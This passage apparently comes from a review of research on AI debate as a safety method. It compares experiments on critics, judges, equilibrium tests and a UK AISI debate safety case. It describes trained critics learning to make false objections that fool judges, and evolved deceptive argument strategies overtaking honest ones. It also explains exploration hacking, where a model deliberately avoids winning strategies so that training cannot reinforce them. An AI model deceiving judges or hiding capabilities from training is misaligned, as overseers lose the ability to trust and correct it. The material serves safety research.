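Other differences probably matter too. The critic spoke last in both experiments, so speaking last can't be the whole explanation. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words and Wells and colleagues to 768 tokens, but Kenton's critic also came to dominate when there was no limit. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems before training. A critic that faces mostly correct solutions can win often only by attacking correct ones, so training rewards false objections. Wells and colleagues present their results as an illustration from a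 single random seed. They worked harder on the debate prompts than on those for the version without a critic, which may have favoured debate.

### Choosing the best sample as a substitute for training

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) searched over sampled statements to predict the effects of training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longer version, 20 replies to each critique. A judge model scored every debate. The researchers then worked backwards, as in a small game tree, to find the most damaging critiques of each solution and select the solutions that held up best against them. They could make either player stronger or weaker without any training by choosing the best of more or fewer samples.

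The method is convenient but costs about $500 per question, and each additional statement multiplies the number of model calls. The main results cover 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

On the programming questions, choosing the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, and letting the proposer reply improved accuracy further. The reply also helped on the puzzles but hurt on the formal proofs. In all three areas, selecting the most damaging critiques made essentially no difference compared with taking whatever critique the model wrote.

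This seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, who report that fixed critics did no better than no critic in preliminary experiments. They conclude that Bob, the critic, has to learn along with Alice, the proposer. The difference could arise because Arcadia Alignment selects solutions separately for each question, so the proposer never carries a trick over from one question to the next. Training allows this, and tricks that fool the judge seem to transfer especially well. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only 20% of their problems, what Alice learned about pleasing the judge carried over to new problems more readily than what she learned from verified answers. A proposer in training can therefore find a trick that works against a fixed critic on every question, but a critic that is also learning can find a way to counter it.

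Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation. Its estimates are also too noisy to rule out a small benefit from better critiques, and selection did help on some questions.

One of its examples shows that a critique can lead to the right verdict for the wrong reason. The problem is to find how many steps a random walk needs on average to visit every point of a star-shaped network, starting at the centre. The proposed formula gives 6 steps for a star with two arms of length one. A critic objected that the correct number is 4, and the judge's probability that the formula was right fell to zero. The critic was right that the formula is wrong, but the correct number is 5. The walk takes one step to reach the first tip and one to return. From the centre it then needs three more on average to reach the other tip, because half the time it goes back to the tip it has already visited.

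### When an untrained critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies debaters that were not trained or optimised for debate. In its version of debate, the critic may agree with the proposer. In the baseline, the proposer argues for its answer without a critic. The paper measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, weighting both equally.

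The critic improved this score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of debater and judge models, and made no significant difference for the other two. Two conditions held for the three successful pairs and failed for the others:

- The critic was better than the judge at recognising whether an answer was correct.
- The judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them.

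For example, when gpt-oss-20b was the judge, it had done its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It seems to have checked less often because the critic's opinion was available. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the successful pairs were also the most capable ones.

In the successful pairs, later replies rarely changed the verdict. The judge reached the same one in 94–99% of cases whether it read only the opening statements or the full debate. This fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that their normal judge didn't need a third statement. They also found that a third statement helped when training with a weakened judge. The two results are compatible, because in training the prospect of a reply can also change what the players learn to write.

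A reader of the accompanying forum post, *When does debate help a weak judge*, objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary, and the researchers conceded the point. Their result shows when a second opinion helps a judge, but not what happens when the critic is rewarded for winning.

| | How the debaters improve | Critic's aim | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | training | get the answer rejected | accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge stayed reliable for longer |
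| Wells and colleagues | training | get the answer rejected | accuracy rose while the judge got worse |
| Arcadia Alignment | choosing the best samples | get the answer rejected | a critic helped, but a stronger critic added little |
| Elasky and colleagues | no optimisation | give its own assessment | a critic helped three of five pairs |

### A population of debate strategies

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* also leaves the model unchanged and evolves the instructions that tell it how to argue. It starts with 35 instructions in seven families, including rationality, authority, flattery and deception. The instructions compete in debates over assigned answers to QuALITY questions. In each generation, the worse half of each family is discarded and a language model writes variants of the rest. The exception is a family of deliberately bad strategies, where the better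 half is discarded. This resembles the growing lists of candidates in double oracle, but the new entries are variations on successful strategies rather than best responses to a particular mixture.

The paper compares instructions selected for winning debates with instructions selected for helping the judge find the right answer. The instructions selected for winning had a smaller gap between their accuracy on training questions and on new ones, by up to 13.94 percentage points. But a small gap is weak evidence of good reasoning, because selection for winning never uses the correct answers and so has less opportunity to fit the training questions. A judge who flipped a coin would have no gap. More impressively, the instructions selected for winning often matched or beat the others on new questions.

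The paper also reports a correlation of 0.89 between a strategy's rating and the judge's accuracy on new questions. The test had ten questions and included the family of deliberately bad strategies, which would raise the correlation even if the good strategies didn't differ much.

In a 20-generation run with 100 questions, the rational strategies led most of the time, but the deceptive ones, whose original instructions included "You lie" and "You invent data", overtook them in the last two generations. If the run had stopped two generations earlier, honest argument would have looked like the best way to win. The paper warns against using persuasion as the only objective because it can reward deception.

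### Good play before a bad judge

In all these experiments, the judge's verdict determines the payoffs, so the truth matters only when it affects the verdict. A strategy can therefore do very well in the game while being useless for finding the truth. Even perfect training wouldn't remove this problem, as a small invented example shows.

Alice either works out her answer carefully or bluffs, and only careful answers are correct. Bob either makes an honest assessment or invents an objection. The entries are Alice's chances of winning:

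| | Bob is honest | Bob invents an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is careful | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Alice bluffs | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Alice does better by being careful whatever Bob does, and Bob's best response is to invent an objection, so this is the only equilibrium. In it, Alice's answers are always correct, Bob's objections are always false, and the judge gets 60% of verdicts wrong. The result resembles what Wells and colleagues found, even though neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

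Now suppose a confident bluff holds up better against invented objections, so that the 0.3 becomes 0.5. Bob then does best to invent an objection if Alice is careful and to be honest if she bluffs, so at equilibrium both players randomise. Alice is careful in only 37.5% of debates. Changing how the judge reacts to one combination of moves therefore makes most of her answers wrong, even though both players' strategies still have zero exploitability.

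Whether debate works therefore depends heavily on the judge, and results with AI judges may not carry over to people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested 507 people and several language models as judges. Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop wasn't statistically significant. The debaters weren't trained to persuade people, so the experiment doesn't show how well human judges would resist debaters that were.

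### Whether play settled down

Alice's win rate against the current Bob can't show whether training has finished, because it may stay constant while both players improve. Kenton and colleagues instead saved versions of the model during training and had each Alice debate Bobs from up to 5% of the training run earlier or later. If the players are at equilibrium, replacing one of them with a later version shouldn't help that player.

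Later versions of Alice did better against the same Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and later versions of Bob did better against the same Alice until about 25%. After those points, neither player improved consistently, and Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycles. Alice's accuracy on new problems also levelled off at around 40%of the way through training.

These results suggest that learning had slowed down. They also count against a rapid cycle late in training, since each new version in such a cycle would beat the previous one. The early improvement is harder to interpret from win rates alone, because comparing only nearby versions can hide a cycle. In the earlier example of plain self-play in rock-paper-scissors, the policy after 9 updates beats the policy after 4 by 0.24 points per game, and the policy after 14 updates beats the one after 9 by 0.52, but the policy after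 14 updates loses to the one after 4 by 0.34. In the debate experiment, the rise in accuracy gives separate evidence that Alice was improving.

The larger gap is that the test includes only strategies that training produced. Play can look balanced even though an untried strategy would win, as when double oracle has found only rock. Learning can also stop because the steps are too small, the judge's votes are too noisy, or changes that help Alice harm Bob, who shares her parameters. In each case, later versions would do no better than earlier ones, but play could still be far from equilibrium.

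A stronger test would freeze Alice and train a new Bob to beat her, which gives a lower bound on her exploitability. Kenton and colleagues did freeze Alice in one experiment, but it doesn't give this bound, because they rewarded Bob for the truth instead of for winning, and the frozen Alice hadn't been through debate training. Any equilibrium would also be specific to the game with the word limit, since Bob had a much better strategy once critiques could be longer.

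### The equilibrium claim in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* in 2025. It considers an AI agent that an AI company has trained by debate and uses for research inside the company. The argument holds only if training has reached an approximate *global* equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by switching to any other strategy, however different. Such equilibria must also produce few wrong answers, training must continue during use, and the agent must work in a setting where a few mistakes can't cause a disaster.

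UK AISI divides the equilibrium claim into three parts:

1. *Two models of realistic size can play at an approximate equilibrium.* This needs a mathematical proof, and the work on prover-estimator debate aims to supply one.
2. *Training has reached a local equilibrium*, where no small change to either model helps it. Diminishing returns from training would support this, along with outputs that look reasonable. The comparisons between nearby versions are evidence of this kind.
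3. *The local equilibrium is also an approximate global one.* Here the sketch has little evidence. Algorithms can find the relevant equilibrium efficiently when the strategies fit in a table, but those of a language model don't, and ordinary training may get stuck.

According to the sketch, the main threat to the third part is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids strategies that would earn a high reward. Training can reinforce only what a model tries, so those strategies never become more common. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it.

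A training run of the size Wells and colleagues describe has about 51,000 debates. If a model uses some winning argument once in 1,000 debates, the argument comes up about 51 times, and training can reinforce it. If the model lowers that rate to one in ten million, the argument has only about a 0.5% chance of coming up at all. Both debaters are usually copies of one model, so the opponent may avoid the same argument, in which case their win rates would look stable.

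Kenton and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this from an experiment in which they instructed Alice to give wrong final answers. Her accuracy started much lower, but training overcame the instruction and brought her accuracy back to about the same peak as before, with or without a critic. But Alice must have given some correct answers early on, or training would have had nothing to reinforce. Kenton and colleagues describe the test as relatively mild, and a model that deliberately kept correct answers out of its samples would be a harder case.

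UK AISI says nobody yet knows how to guarantee sufficient exploration, but it lists several ideas. One is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed, much like the exploitability test described above. This could miss the problem, because if Bob is avoiding the winning argument, he may keep avoiding it. Another idea is to take many samples from a different model that the developers trust and check whether the best ones beat the trained debater. That model is unlikely to hide the same arguments, but it may be too weak to find them. UK AISI also expects to need new methods for examining a model's internal workings.
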